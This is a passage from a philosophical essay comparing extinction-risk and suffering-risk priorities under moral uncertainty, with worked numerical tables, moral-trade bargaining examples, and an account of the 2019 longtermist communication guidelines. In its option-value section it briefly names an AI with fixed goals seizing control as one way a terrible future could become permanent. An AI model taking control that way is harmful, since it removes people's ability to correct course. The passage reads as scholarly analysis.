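The symmetric view and the view that creating happiness has no value agree on how bad suffering is, so suffering can serve as a common unit for comparing them. Suppose a person has credence *p* in the symmetric view and 1 − *p* in the other.

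- A unit of suffering is worth −1 on both views, so its expected value is −1.
- A unit of happiness in a new life is worth +1 on the symmetric view and 0 on the other, so its expected value is *p*.

Suppose a person has credence *p* in a symmetric view, on which happiness and suffering matter equally, and puts the rest in a view on which only suffering matters. If both views give suffering the same weight, a unit of suffering counts 1/*p* times as much as a unit of happiness in expectation. A person with 25% credence in the symmetric view should therefore act as if suffering mattered four times as much as happiness, even if they would never endorse that exchange rate as a moral principle.

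In the earlier example, a surviving humanity had a 60% chance of a future worth +100, a 35% chance of +5 and a 5% chance of −100, so the expected happiness was 61.75 and the expected suffering was 5. With happiness weighted by *p*, survival is worth 61.75*p* − 5, and turning the worst future into the middling one gains 100 + 5*p*.

| Credence in the symmetric view | Weight of suffering relative to happiness | Value of survival | Gain from averting the worst future | How much probability s-risk work must move, compared with extinction work |
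|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 56.75 | 105 | 0.54 times as much |
| 90% | 1.1 | 50.6 | 104.5 | 0.48 times as much |
| 50% | 2 | 25.9 | 102.5 | 0.25 times as much |
| 25% | 4 | 10.4 | 101.3 | 0.10 times as much |
| 10% | 10 | 1.2 | 100.5 | 0.01 times as much |
| 5% | 20 | −1.9 | 100.3 | Any amount, since survival is bad |

A classical utilitarian with a 10% doubt about the value of creating happiness has to change very little. The argument becomes powerful only for people with serious doubts, and the survey participants in the previous section mostly thought that creating happy people was good. At the other end of the table, the rule implies that even someone who is 90% sure that happy new lives add no value should regard survival as slightly good. Survival becomes bad only when credence in the symmetric view falls below about 8%.

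Moral uncertainty strengthens the case for s-risk work much less when the future at stake is mixed. A future with 99 units of happiness and 1 of suffering is worth 99*p* − 1, which stays positive until *p* drops to about 0.01. If this future replaces the worst one in the example, a person with a credence of 25% should prefer s-risk work only if it moves about 17 times as much probability as extinction work. This threshold is still high, though lower than the 67 times that someone certain of the symmetric view would require.

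### The choice of a common unit

All these figures depend on fixing the unit by suffering. Rozendal shows how much this matters with a milder rival to the symmetric view, on which creating a miserable life is ten times as bad as creating an equally happy life is good. This can mean either of two things:

- Misery is as bad as symmetric views imply, and happiness is worth only a tenth as much as they imply.
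- Happiness is as good as symmetric views imply, and misery is ten times as bad as they imply.

The rival view can be read as giving happiness a tenth of the weight it has in the symmetric view, or as giving suffering ten times its weight. These readings are equivalent within the rival view but give different results under moral uncertainty. With equal credence in the two views, the first reading gives happiness an average weight of 0.55 and suffering a weight of 1, so suffering counts about 1.8 times as much. The second gives happiness a weight of 1 and suffering an average weight of 5.5, so suffering counts 5.5 times as much. In the running example, the threshold for s-risk work is then 0.28 if the theories share a unit of suffering, and 0.06 if they share a unit of happiness.

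The choice can even determine whether a future is better than extinction. One of Rozendal's futures has twice as much happiness as suffering, say 10 units and 5. Its value is +5 on the symmetric view. On the rival view, it is 1 − 5 = −4 if suffering counts the same on both views, and 10 − 50 = −40 if happiness does. The average across the two views is +0.5 in the first case and −17.5 in the second.

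Rozendal thought that giving a unit of suffering the same weight on both views unfairly favoured the symmetric view. If we have equal credence in each view, the average weight of happiness can then never fall below half that of suffering, however extreme the rival view is. But giving a unit of happiness the same weight on both views unfairly favours the rival. If the rival treats suffering as 1,000 times as bad as the symmetric view does, the average weight of suffering rises to about 500, and the symmetric view has little influence on the result.

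The better choice of unit probably depends on why a person finds the rival view plausible. A shared unit of suffering suits someone drawn to the procreation asymmetry, who need not think that agony is worse than others suppose. Someone who has seen terrible pain and concluded that others underestimate it has a reason to use a shared unit of happiness instead. Advocates of s-risk work who want figures that sceptics will accept should use the suffering unit, because it gives the weaker result for their case.

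### Large numbers

Greaves and Ord asked how expected moral value changes as populations grow. They compared the Total View with the Average View, views on which extra people have diminishing value, and views on which only present people count, or only people who will exist whatever one does. In the cases they studied, the importance of the choice keeps growing with the number of possible people on the Total View, but has a limit on each of the rival views. If the population is large enough, the Total View therefore determines which option has the highest expected moral value, as long as one has any credence in it, however small.

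They also estimated whether real populations are large enough. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century who live for 100 years. The present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The future holds 10,000 generations, so on the Total View the reduction is worth a tenth of a generation's wellbeing, while the sacrifice is a thousandth. The net gain is 99 times the loss as counted by a view that considers only present people. The Total View therefore determines the choice if it has more than about 1% as much credence as that rival view. For settling 100,000 planets, they estimated a ratio of 100 million under fairly cautious assumptions.

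Strictly, the winning view is one of the Critical Level views, on which an extra life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds a certain level. The Total View sets that level at zero. Credences in several such views combine into credence in a single view, whose critical level is the average of theirs, weighted by credence. For example, 40% credence in the Total View and 10% in a view with a critical level of 50 have the same effect as 50% credence in a view with a critical level of 10.

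This reasoning can also favour rivals of the Total View, so it is a weaker argument for preventing extinction under moral uncertainty than it first appears. Greaves and Ord stated that a rival can resist the Total View only if the harm it attributes to the option the Total View favours also grows without limit as the population grows. They doubted that any serious theory met this condition. Rozendal answered that views with an asymmetry between happiness and suffering do. If a civilisation doubles in size and the same share of its members are in agony, the amount of agony doubles too, and on these views its badness need not level off.

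Suppose a future contains *N* people, with an average of *h* units of happiness and *s* units of suffering each. Its value is *N*(*h* − *s*) on the symmetric view and −*Ns* on the view that gives creating happiness no value. The expected moral value is

*N*(*ph* − *s*).

A larger *N* makes the future matter more but cannot change whether it is good or bad, which depends on whether *p* is greater than *s*/*h*. If a future has ten times as much happiness as suffering, a person should want it only if their credence in the symmetric view exceeds 10%, whether it contains a million people or 10<sup>35</sup>.

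Views whose stakes have a limit still lose their influence when the numbers are large enough, and this can strengthen the case for reducing s-risks. Someone might have 60% credence in views of that kind, 30% in the view that creating happiness has no value, and 10% in a symmetric view. For choices about cosmic populations, they should ignore the 60% and act as if they had 75% credence in the view that creating happiness has no value and 25% in the symmetric view. The view that happy lives have diminishing value also favors reducing suffering at this scale, because it limits the value of happiness but not the disvalue of suffering.

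High critical levels are also a reason to doubt the value of expansion. If most people in a settled galaxy had pleasant but mediocre lives, someone with enough credence in a high critical level would have to count each of those lives as a loss. Greaves and Ord accept that this could reverse their conclusion. But a galaxy of mediocre lives would not be an s-risk, so this argument has little bearing on preventing agony.

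Their analysis also leaves out theories on which some populations are neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as others. Defenders of the procreation asymmetry may need such a theory. To include one in the formula above, one must first decide what values to assign to the populations it doesn't rank.

### Variance voting and the moral parliament

Gloor gave expected moral value only some weight, because he thought that following whichever view has more at stake predictably favours upside-focused views. Two other methods are meant to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence.

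Variance voting rescales the theories so that the options' values have the same variance under each theory. Rozendal compares this to giving each theory an equal amount of credit to spread over the options. Suppose a donor with 25% credence in the symmetric view can support either an extinction project or an s-risk project. The extinction project shifts one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival, and the s-risk project shifts 0.05 points from the worst future to the middling one. Doing nothing is worth 0.

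| | Extinction project | S-risk project |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric view (25%) | +0.57 | +0.05 |
| Creating happiness has no value (75%) | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Expected moral value | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Variance voting | −0.36 | +0.97 |

Expected moral value favours the extinction project because much more is at stake on the symmetric view. Variance voting removes that advantage and favours the s-risk project, as it would for anyone with less than about 55% credence in the symmetric view. Under expected moral value, the s-risk project wins only if that credence is below about 16%.

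Unfortunately, the result depends on which options go into the calculation. Suppose we add an imaginary project that would eliminate the worst future. It would be extremely valuable on both views, so both would have nearly the same variance and the rescaling would hardly change anything. The extinction project would then score about twice as much as the ordinary s-risk project. Adding a project that nobody can fund would therefore reverse the order of the real ones.

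A defender could avoid this by calculating the variance over all possible options. But Rozendal points out that we do not know how large future populations could be or how to distribute probability over them, and each theory's variance depends on both. Greaves and Ord say that under methods of this type "all bets are off" about whether the Total View prevails in practice.

In a moral parliament, each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates debate, bargain and vote. If 25 delegates represent the symmetric view and 75 the other, a simple vote gives everything to the s-risk project, while the reverse split gives everything to preventing extinction. This would be no better than following the theory one finds most plausible, so the delegates need a reason to bargain.

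One way to supply it is to settle disputes by a lottery weighted by seats. The lottery gives the extinction project a 25% chance, and is worth 0.18 on the symmetric view and 0.025 on the other. Suppose some AI safety work would move 0.4 points from extinction to survival and 0.05 from the worst future to the middling one. This work would be worth 0.28 on the symmetric view and 0.03 on the other, so both groups of delegates would prefer it to the lottery. Gloor expected an uncertain person's portfolio to include much work that is valuable on both kinds of view and little that does serious harm on either.

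The parliament's weakness is that its results depend on invented bargaining rules. It may be more useful for finding compromises than for calculating what morality requires. Variance voting gives exact answers, but only after someone has made the harder decision about what to compare. In this example, both methods give s-risks more weight than expected moral value does. A person with 90% credence in the symmetric view would support the extinction project under all three methods.

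### Views that swamp the rest

Expected moral value has a more serious problem with lexical views, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering. If the lexical and symmetric views share a unit of happiness, suffering must be infinitely bad on the lexical view, and infinity multiplied by any nonzero credence is still infinity. Any realistic future contains some suffering, so even a person with a one-in-a-billion credence in the lexical view would have to prefer painless extinction to survival.

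This argument is unwelcome to s-risk advocates because it leads to the same conclusion as Smart's benevolent world-exploder. It is also easy to reverse. Someone might give a tiny credence to the view that humanity's existence is infinitely valuable. The stakes would then be infinite on both sides, and ordinary arithmetic could not compare them.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss the problem through the example of Doug, who has some credence in an absolute ban on lying and could save lives by telling a lie. They reply mainly that expected value has the same trouble with tiny probabilities of enormous value in everyday, non-moral cases, so whatever solves the problem there should also solve it under moral uncertainty. The solutions have their own drawbacks. For example, capping how good or bad an outcome can be removes the infinities, but it makes the value of preventing a disaster today depend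 oddly on how much has already happened.

They also suggest treating an absolutist theory as a ranking of options, with no information about how much worse one option is than another, and then applying the Borda rule, which scores each option by its place in the ranking. For the three choices above, the lexical ranking from best to worst is the s-risk project, doing nothing, then the extinction project. The symmetric ranking is the extinction project, the s-risk project, then doing nothing. If first, second and third place get 2, 1 and 0 points, the s-risk project wins only when a person's credence in the lexical view is more than a third. This prevents swamping, although someone who holds a lexical view may object that it leaves out the infinite gap between options, which is central to their view.

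Another remedy is to be uncertain about the unit as well. If the lexical and symmetric views share a unit of suffering, happiness is infinitely small on the lexical view, which then behaves like the view that gives happiness no value. Suppose someone has 1% credence in the lexical view, 10% in a symmetric view that shares its unit of suffering, and 89% in a symmetric view that shares its unit of happiness. The stakes on the first two views are infinitely larger than on the third, so the third has no effect. Suffering then gets a weight of 11% and happiness 10%, so suffering counts only 1.1 times as much. In the running example, this puts the threshold for s-risk work at about 0.49, close to the original 0.54.

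This result depends entirely on the figure of 10%. If it were 0.05%, suffering would count 21 times as much, and survival would be bad. A decision about the fate of humanity would rest on a tiny credence about how two theories' units correspond, and hardly anyone could claim to have estimated that credence. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that solutions imported from decision theory will succeed and argues that rescaling theories by their statistical spread fails to solve the problem.

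Greaves and Ord suggest when to distrust the rule. A tiny credence that it is good to set cats on fire should never govern anyone's decisions, but insuring a house against an unlikely fire is sensible. They think their own result resembles insurance, because the Total View deserves a credence of at least 1% or so and recommends nothing repugnant in the cases they consider. The 1/*p* argument passes the same test for someone with a credence of 25%, since it recommends work that nearly everyone would think good. A one-in-a-billion credence that would lead the rule to recommend human extinction fails the test, because the credence is tiny and the recommendation is repugnant.

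### Leaving the decision to later generations

People this uncertain should perhaps postpone the decision, because extinction is permanent, while a surviving humanity could study ethics for centuries before deciding what to do. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from Rozendal's thesis, traces this argument to Bostrom and MacAskill. Bostrom wrote that people unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. MacAskill added that if humanity continues, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct in the future". Some effective altruists have concluded that even a 1% to 20% credence in upside-focused views is enough to make preventing extinction a top priority.

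Because an option is valuable only to someone who can use it, Rozendal asks whether a future humanity would be able to change course and whether it would want to.

| | Wants to change a bad course | Does not want to |
|---|---|---|
| Able to | The option has value, but the future is probably good already | The option goes unused |
| Unable to | The option is useless | The option is useless |

Gloor had made the same reply, arguing that the option to stop exists mainly in futures where it is least needed. If thoughtful, altruistic people control the future and are willing to change their minds, most of the worst outcomes are already ruled out. Most of the danger comes from futures in which such people never take charge, or do so only after events have passed a point of no return.

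In the running example, all the suffering is in the worst future. Someone with 5% credence in the symmetric view values survival at −1.9. If people in the worst future could always recognise their situation and end it, this option would make the value of survival positive, at +3.1. If they could do so in only one in ten such futures, survival would still be worth −1.4. If only people in the very good and middling futures had the option, it would add no value, because they would have no suffering to prevent.

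The worst future could become permanent in several ways. An AI with fixed goals might take control. Settlers might spread to other stars before anyone had reflected for long, and the distance between them would then make it very hard to coordinate. Even a society that reflected carefully might reach conclusions that a suffering-focused person would dread. It might decide, for example, that criminals deserve endless punishment, or that a magnificent civilisation is worth any amount of pain.

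Gloor still saw some merit in the argument. He accepted that some risk of suffering would remain even after long reflection, and that later generations, who will know more, could reduce it. They might discover, for instance, that the greatest danger was a failure to relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, in which case humanity's absence would be a disaster. He also thought that people's later opinions might be evidence about how good the future is. If most people come to hold upside-focused views after reflection, they will presumably build the future those views recommend, so survival is worth more on those views than it seems today.

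For these reasons, Gloor said that the option to decide later makes preventing extinction considerably more important, and is highly relevant for anyone with a reasonably large credence in upside-focused views. He denied only that it makes preventing extinction the top priority for someone with a small credence in them. This seems right, because the original argument counts the harm that wise descendants might avoid but leaves out the harm that would happen because they were unwise or powerless.

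Bostrom's version also supports more than preventing extinction, because he wanted to preserve humanity's ability to steer its future, and people can lose that ability while everyone remains alive. A person who wants to keep options open therefore has a reason to prevent an uncontrolled AI or a permanent dictatorship from taking over, even if neither would kill anyone. DiGiovanni also expects s-risks to be most likely after such a takeover. Preventing a deadly pandemic keeps a good future possible but does little to ensure that anyone will be able to reject a terrible one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) goes further than Bostrom and rejects his suggestion that reducing existential risk should be the sole priority of impartial altruists, because many other actions can substantially change the long-term future.

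## Moral cooperation and the search for shared priorities

The delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary and bargain on behalf of one undecided person, but real people with opposing moral views can bargain too. A classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian who are both certain of being right may each achieve more by taking the other's aims into account. The essayist Brian Tomasik, who wanted to reduce suffering and had serious reservations about settling space, argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) that compromise is important "even when you don't care in the slightest" about what the other side wants.

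Cooperation also doesn't require a common unit for different moral theories. Each side only has to compare a deal, on its own scale, with what would happen without it. In *Moral Trade*, published two years after his essay against negative utilitarianism, Ord (2015) contrasts this with moral uncertainty. A morally uncertain person and a pair of people who disagree should both rule out any option that is worse on one view and no better on the other. But only the pair has a default, the outcome if they fail to agree. Neither of them has to accept a deal they consider worse than the default, so a view with enormous or even infinite stakes cannot swamp the other, as it can when a morally uncertain person maximizes expected moral value.

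### How both sides can gain

Ord calls a trade moral if differences between people's moral views make it possible. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer on farms, while Paul thinks animals don't matter morally but gives a tenth of his income to help poor people abroad. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. Each gets something valuable for a small sacrifice, though neither has changed the other's mind.

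People can trade even when they directly oppose each other. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to one that supports gun control. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so if both would rather Oxfam got the $2,000, they should give it to Oxfam instead.

Tomasik applied similar reasoning to the long-term future. He imagined deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing for control with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists may care more about rare species and large animals than about vast numbers of termites. A compromise that removed the suffering in the parts of nature they value least might be worth 60 to each side.

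Splitting resources works because each side can satisfy its most important wishes first. Tomasik noted that someone who gets increasing returns from resources would rather gamble on getting all of them. If the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, a brain made from half the available matter is worth only a quarter as much as one made from all of it. An even chance of getting everything is then twice as good as a guaranteed half. He thought such values were rare.

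In a later essay, *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Tomasik proposed a bargain about space settlement. People whose main concern is suffering would accept others' ambition to settle space. In return, people who favour settlement would work harder to reduce the suffering it causes, and would put more effort into making it humane and well governed than into making it more likely. This deal should be attractive because most upside-focused views also count less suffering as an improvement.

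### A worked example

Suppose an upside-focused group and a suffering-focused group each have enough money for one project. They can choose the same one, which then does twice as much good.

| Project | Value to the upside-focused group | Value to the suffering-focused group |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 10 | −2 |
| Reducing s-risks | 2 | 10 |
| Shared project | 8 | 8 |

The project to prevent extinction has a negative value for the suffering-focused group because survivors might spread suffering through space. If each group funds its favourite project, the upside-focused group gets 10 + 2 = 12 and the suffering-focused group gets −2 + 10 = 8. If both fund the shared project, each gets 16, although neither ranks that project first.

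Each group would do even better if it broke the agreement while the other kept to it. In this table, the upside-focused group's total comes first.

| | Suffering-focused group funds the s-risk project | Suffering-focused group funds the shared project |
|---|---|---|
| **Upside-focused group funds the extinction project** | 12, 8 | 18, 6 |
| **Upside-focused group funds the shared project** | 10, 18 | 16, 16 |

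Whatever the other group does, each gains 2 by returning to its favourite. If both do so, they end up with 12 and 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Tomasik thought groups of altruists often face one. In his own example, fans of two rival text editors are preparing for the same fair. Each club attracts more new members per hour by decorating its own booth than by helping to organise the event, but both would do better if both helped.

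Some shared projects are not valuable enough for both groups to agree to fund them. If the project above were worth only 5 to each group, joint funding would give each a total of 10. The suffering-focused group would welcome the increase from 8, but the upside-focused group would refuse because it already has 12.

A side payment can sometimes make such a deal work. Ord discusses two people who could achieve more by working together on either one's project, but who each slightly prefer working alone to joining the other. One of them could join in return for a gift to a charity of their choice, or they could toss a coin to choose the project. In the example, suppose the shared project is worth 5.5 to each group. Joint funding then yields only 11 each, but the upside-focused group could keep 30% of its money in the extinction project. The totals would then be 12.35 for the upside-focused group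 and 8.75 for the suffering-focused group, so both gain. If the shared project is worth 5, this no longer works, because the upside-focused group would have to keep at least 40% of its money in the extinction project, and the suffering-focused group could accept no more than about 29%.

### Trust

Groups have less reason to cheat when they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose each group would stop cooperating for good if the other cheated. By cheating, the upside-focused group would gain 2 once but lose 4 in every later round, so it does at least as well by cooperating if there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round. The suffering-focused group would lose 8 in every later round, so for it a one-in-five chance is enough. Longtermist organisations often share donors, conferences and job applicants, which makes further dealings likely.

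Tomasik also relied on reputation, gratitude and the value of a general norm of helping others when doing so requires little sacrifice. He advised against cheating in secret, because one slip could ruin a reputation. But he did not recommend helping people who never reciprocate. He thought that US President Barack Obama had repeatedly made concessions to his Republican opponents and got nothing in return, and that people in such a position should stop conceding.

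Ord adds a difficulty that particularly affects longtermists, many of whom are consequentialists. If nobody can enforce a deal and nobody would find out about a breach, most forms of consequentialism imply that it is wrong to keep one's side of the deal when the resources would do more good elsewhere. Someone who thinks breaking promises is forbidden may be a better trading partner. Consequentialists can get around this problem by checking each other's accounts or by placing money with a third party, which they lose if they break the deal.

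Even after checking someone's accounts, a trading partner cannot tell what that person would have done without the deal. Ord uses the term "counterfactual trust" for confidence about this. Victoria gains nothing from the agreement if Paul was about to give up meat anyway, and even Paul may not know whether he was. The same problem arises if the upside-focused group values the shared project at 11, more than the 10 it assigns to preventing extinction, because it will then fund the shared project with or without an agreement. The suffering-focused group can get 8 from that funding and another 10 by keeping its own money in s-risk work, for a total of 18, whereas joining the shared project would give it only 16. If the upside-focused group insisted on a shared priority, it would be asking the other group for a concession without making one itself.

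Vinding (2020) is more concerned with how altruists treat each other. In *Why altruists should be cooperative*, he uses "cooperative" to mean both friendly and willing to compromise, and argues that friendliness often makes compromise possible. Hostility drives away potential allies, including people who would give s-risk work only weak support. He also thinks the most worrying s-risks probably involve agents who cause suffering deliberately, mostly because of conflict or animosity. If so, polarisation, hatred and revenge would be major risk factors, and altruists who provoke others might make their own values a target.

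If Vinding is right, s-risk reducers have a reason to cooperate even when nobody reciprocates, because a less hostile world is safer. But it is doubtful how much a few altruists can change the general level of hostility. Vinding also accepts that people can be too accommodating, for example because they fear confrontation, and that cooperation should not stop anyone from defending victims of extreme suffering.

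### Cooperation without contact

Most of these reasons apply only if someone can reward or punish what one does. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Caspar Oesterheld (2017) proposed a reason that doesn't require this. He started from a game devised by the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or to defect, which gives themselves $5. Each player gets $38 if all cooperate but only $5 if all defect. Yet a player who treats the others' choices as fixed always earns $5 more by defecting.

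But suppose the players know that they reason in very similar ways. Each player's choice is then evidence that the others will choose the same. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if it raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by more than about 13 percentage points (38 × 0.13 is about 5). Hofstadter called this way of reasoning "superrationality".

Oesterheld combined it with the hypothesis that the universe is so large that it contains many beings who reason as we do but have different values. He imagined a suffering reducer in a world where hardly any suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which she values at 1, or help create a happy society with art and science, which distant beings with other values would value at 100. Somewhere else, an art lover may be able to relieve a lot of suffering while giving up little art. If their decisions are correlated,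 the suffering reducer's generosity is evidence that the art lover will be generous too. They can never communicate, and the being who benefits from her generosity need not be the one who helps her.

If this is sound, a symmetric utilitarian should give some weight to suffering-focused values even if nobody on Earth who holds them has anything to trade. The weight would depend on what similar reasoners throughout the universe value, and Oesterheld thought we have at least weak evidence about that. But the argument relies on a disputed view of rational choice. Critics can reply that a decision made here has no effect on a distant galaxy, so a person should not count what happens there as a benefit of the decision. Oesterheld acknowledged that most philosophers reject superrationality and that no experiment could settle the dispute, since it concerns what would have happened if someone had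 chosen differently.

He also thought that the argument has few implications for how people on Earth deal with each other, because there are too few of us for weak correlations to add up and ordinary reasons such as reputation usually matter more. Hofstadter's trial supports this caution, since 14 of his 20 friends and colleagues defected, and some of those who cooperated did so for other reasons. In the worked example, the upside-focused group's cooperation would need to raise the probability that the other group cooperates by more than a third, which is a lot to expect of two organisations with different staff and habits of thought.

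Later work renamed the idea "evidential cooperation in large worlds". *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes its claims as speculative and expects future decision-makers to be better able to act on the idea, because they will know far more about which other values exist. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the research says that this work is not currently one of the organisation's priorities. The case for cooperating over s-risks is stronger when it rests on trade between people who can meet.

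### Baumann's common ground

Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, listed projects that almost all longtermists could support. He was responding to tension within effective altruism over the value of preventing extinction, and looked for ways to improve the future if civilisation survives. His list covers better values, compromise between rivals, foresight and sound political systems. For each of these, the test from the worked example is whether an upside-focused longtermist would choose the work only because it reduces s-risks or would choose it anyway.

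Baumann's "better values" are impartial altruism, concern for all sentient beings, and concern for future individuals as well as present ones. Longtermists would promote concern for the future anyway, since their own view depends on it. Concern for animals and artificial minds is a bigger gain for s-risk reducers, because these are the most likely victims of s-risks. An upside-focused longtermist who expects most future happiness to be digital also has some reason to promote this concern, but might spend the money elsewhere without cooperation. The two groups would disagree if one tried to persuade the public that suffering matters most and the other that creating happiness matters just as much. They would then be in Rebecca and Christopher's position, and could agree to promote concern for all sentient beings instead.

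Nearly every longtermist would favour compromise between rivals even without considering s-risks. A war between great powers could lead to extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and Baumann also regards conflict as a key risk factor for s-risks. He hopes that advanced technology will make compromises easier. For example, meat grown from cells could spare animals without anyone having to change their diet. Within this work, s-risk reducers have a special interest in preventing threats to create suffering, and a project that only made war less likely might do little about such threats.

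Foresight includes careful moral reflection, research into what the future may hold, and caution about powerful technologies. Baumann's main example is work on the safety and governance of advanced AI, which upside-focused longtermists already support because they fear extinction or a permanent loss of control. Slowing the development of technology for settling space is harder to agree on. Baumann mentions the view that imprudent settlement could increase both extinction risks and s-risks, but someone who hopes for a vast happy civilisation will want the delay to end. Both sides may also support moral reflection because each expects it to vindicate its own view, though they cannot both be right.

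A sound political system would help to prevent a permanent global dictatorship, especially one under a malevolent leader. Such a regime might inflict suffering on an enormous scale. It would also destroy most of what upside-focused longtermists hope for, so they already have ample reason to oppose it. Baumann was unsure how tractable political reform is.

In most of these areas, upside-focused longtermists would support at least some of the work even if they had never heard of s-risks. People worried about s-risks therefore benefit without having to fund that work themselves. But, as with DiGiovanni's example of political polarisation, this is also a reason for them not to move their own money into those areas unless they can find neglected projects there.

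Trading over how people carry out a project may achieve more than trading over which area they work in. Suppose the upside-focused group can fund an ordinary AI safety project worth 10 to itself and 1 to the suffering-focused group, or a version with extra precautions against the worst failures, worth 9 and 8. Without a trade, it will choose the ordinary version. Adding the precautions would lower the project's value to the upside-focused group by 1 and raise its value to the suffering-focused group by 7. In return, the suffering-focused group could move a fifth of its money from the s-risk project to the shared project in the first table. The upside-focused group would gain 1.2 from this move and the suffering-focused group would lose 0.4, so the whole trade would leave both better off.

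### What a small group can buy

Tomasik acknowledged that bargains depend on power. Each side can demand roughly what it would expect to get by fighting, so a group with few resources can demand little. His advice to be nicer to more powerful value systems likewise gives larger groups relatively little reason to help a small one, such as s-risk reducers.

Suppose, using the payoffs from the first table, that the upside-focused group has 50 units of money and the suffering-focused group has one. If each funds its favourite project, their totals are 502 and −90. If both put everything into the shared project, each would get 408, so the larger group would refuse. A smaller exchange could still benefit both. If the suffering-focused group moves its one unit to the shared project, the larger group gains 6. The larger group loses 2 for each unit it moves in return, so it will move fewer than three.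 If it moves two, the totals become 504 and −72.

The small group gains a lot from this trade. Without the group, the total on its own values would have been −100. Spending its unit alone improves this by 10, and trading improves it by 28. But the larger group still spends 48 of its 50 units as before. The small group may therefore accomplish nearly three times as much as it could alone and still leave longtermists' overall priorities almost unchanged.

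A small group can offer more than money. It may have expertise that others lack, or be willing to show restraint in public, as the Effective Altruism Foundation urged in its 2019 guidelines. It may also grow. Tomasik thought the movement to reduce wild animals' suffering had so much potential that it should not settle early for too little. He compared it to a startup deciding whether to sell, and gave the example of Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010. By 2012 Groupon's market value had fallen below that offer, so the example also shows the danger of waiting.

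A group could also gain bargaining power by doing, or threatening to do, things that others would pay it to stop. Ord worries that if people paid others to stop eating meat, someone might start eating it in order to be paid. He expects people to stop offering trades if they come to believe the offers make things worse. Similarly, a suffering-focused group might threaten to obstruct work against extinction unless others funded work on s-risks. Such a threat would also be disastrous for trust in a group already suspected of favouring the end of the world.

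### Work that only one side values

People searching for shared priorities can overlook the projects that s-risk reducers have most reason to fund. Those who care mainly about extinction are unlikely to develop precautions like Daniel's AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. If every s-risk reducer switched to shared priorities, there might be nobody left to develop such precautions.

The loss could exceed the gains from trade. Suppose the s-risk project is worth 20 to the suffering-focused group instead of 10, because nobody has yet worked on such precautions. If each group funds its favourite project, the suffering-focused group gets 18 and the other group gets 12. If both fund the shared project, each still gets 16, so the suffering-focused group should refuse. Once the best neglected projects have funding, the shared project may become the better choice. A group with several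 projects to fund could therefore fund the most neglected s-risk work first and offer to trade with the rest of its money.

Baumann's list also leaves out preventing extinction, the other side's favourite cause. He did not consider this work uncooperative, and noted that many value systems support it, though not necessarily all suffering-focused ones. Preventing nuclear war might also make politics more stable, which s-risk reducers should welcome.

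### Whose reason is it?

Paul gives up meat under his agreement with Victoria, but he still believes that animals have no moral importance. Similarly, a symmetric utilitarian who funds s-risk research as part of a trade gains a reason to help people who worry about s-risks, but s-risks become no more important on the utilitarian's own view. That reason would disappear if those people lost interest or broke the agreement, even though the danger of astronomical suffering would be unchanged.

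The same reason to cooperate would apply to any equally powerful group with equally good terms to offer, even one that cared only about preserving ecosystems or creating beautiful objects. A negative utilitarian who makes such a bargain also takes on obligations, and may have to support projects that help humanity survive and spread.

Oesterheld illustrated the distinction with an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain. To avoid punishment, she should act exactly as a devout Catholic would, but her goals remain egoistic. Longtermists who work on s-risks as part of a trade would likewise act, within the limits of that trade, as though they shared the s-risk reducers' values. Someone who looked only at their grants could easily think they agreed that s-risks deserve priority.

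## The 2019 communication guidelines and the dispute over candour

In 2019, longtermists focused on existential risks and those focused on s-risks tried a trade in which each group would change how it wrote about the future. The Effective Altruism Foundation reported that the two groups had hardly collaborated until 2018, although both worked on AI. After asking other longtermists for feedback, the foundation had shifted from public moral advocacy towards research on reducing s-risks. It then worked on two sets of guidelines with Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who handled effective altruism grants at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder. The foundation's guidelines were for people worried about s-risks, and Beckstead's were for other longtermists. Both circulated only in private at first.

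### What each side was asked to write

Vollmer and colleagues wrote the foundation's guidelines in March 2019 and revised them until September. They wanted people to follow the guidelines everywhere, from social media to scholarly publications. Their main advice was to write about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. Anyone who still wanted to discuss that should go "beyond academic norms" in presenting the best objections and, where appropriate, mention that many effective altruists accept them. The suggested reading included Beckstead's dissertation, Christiano's essay on why the future might be good and Shulman's on pain and pleasure.

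A checklist told writers to imagine their least sophisticated reader and ask whether that person might conclude that it was right to increase the risk of extinction. It also told them to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context, and allowed them to share riskier material privately among researchers.

Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, asked longtermists to acknowledge that humanity might survive into a future containing great suffering, and to avoid giving the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction. The guidelines' endorsers included Open Philanthropy, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the philosophers Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord.

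| Subject | Advice to people worried about s-risks | Advice to other longtermists |
|---|---|---|
| How good the future will be | Avoid discussing how it could be bad overall | Acknowledge that it could contain great suffering even if humanity survives |
| Disputed moral assumptions | Include some of the best arguments against one's own view | Point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject |
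| Practical work | Write about reducing s-risks, and acknowledge other ways to improve the future | Where appropriate, mention ways to reduce astronomical harms |
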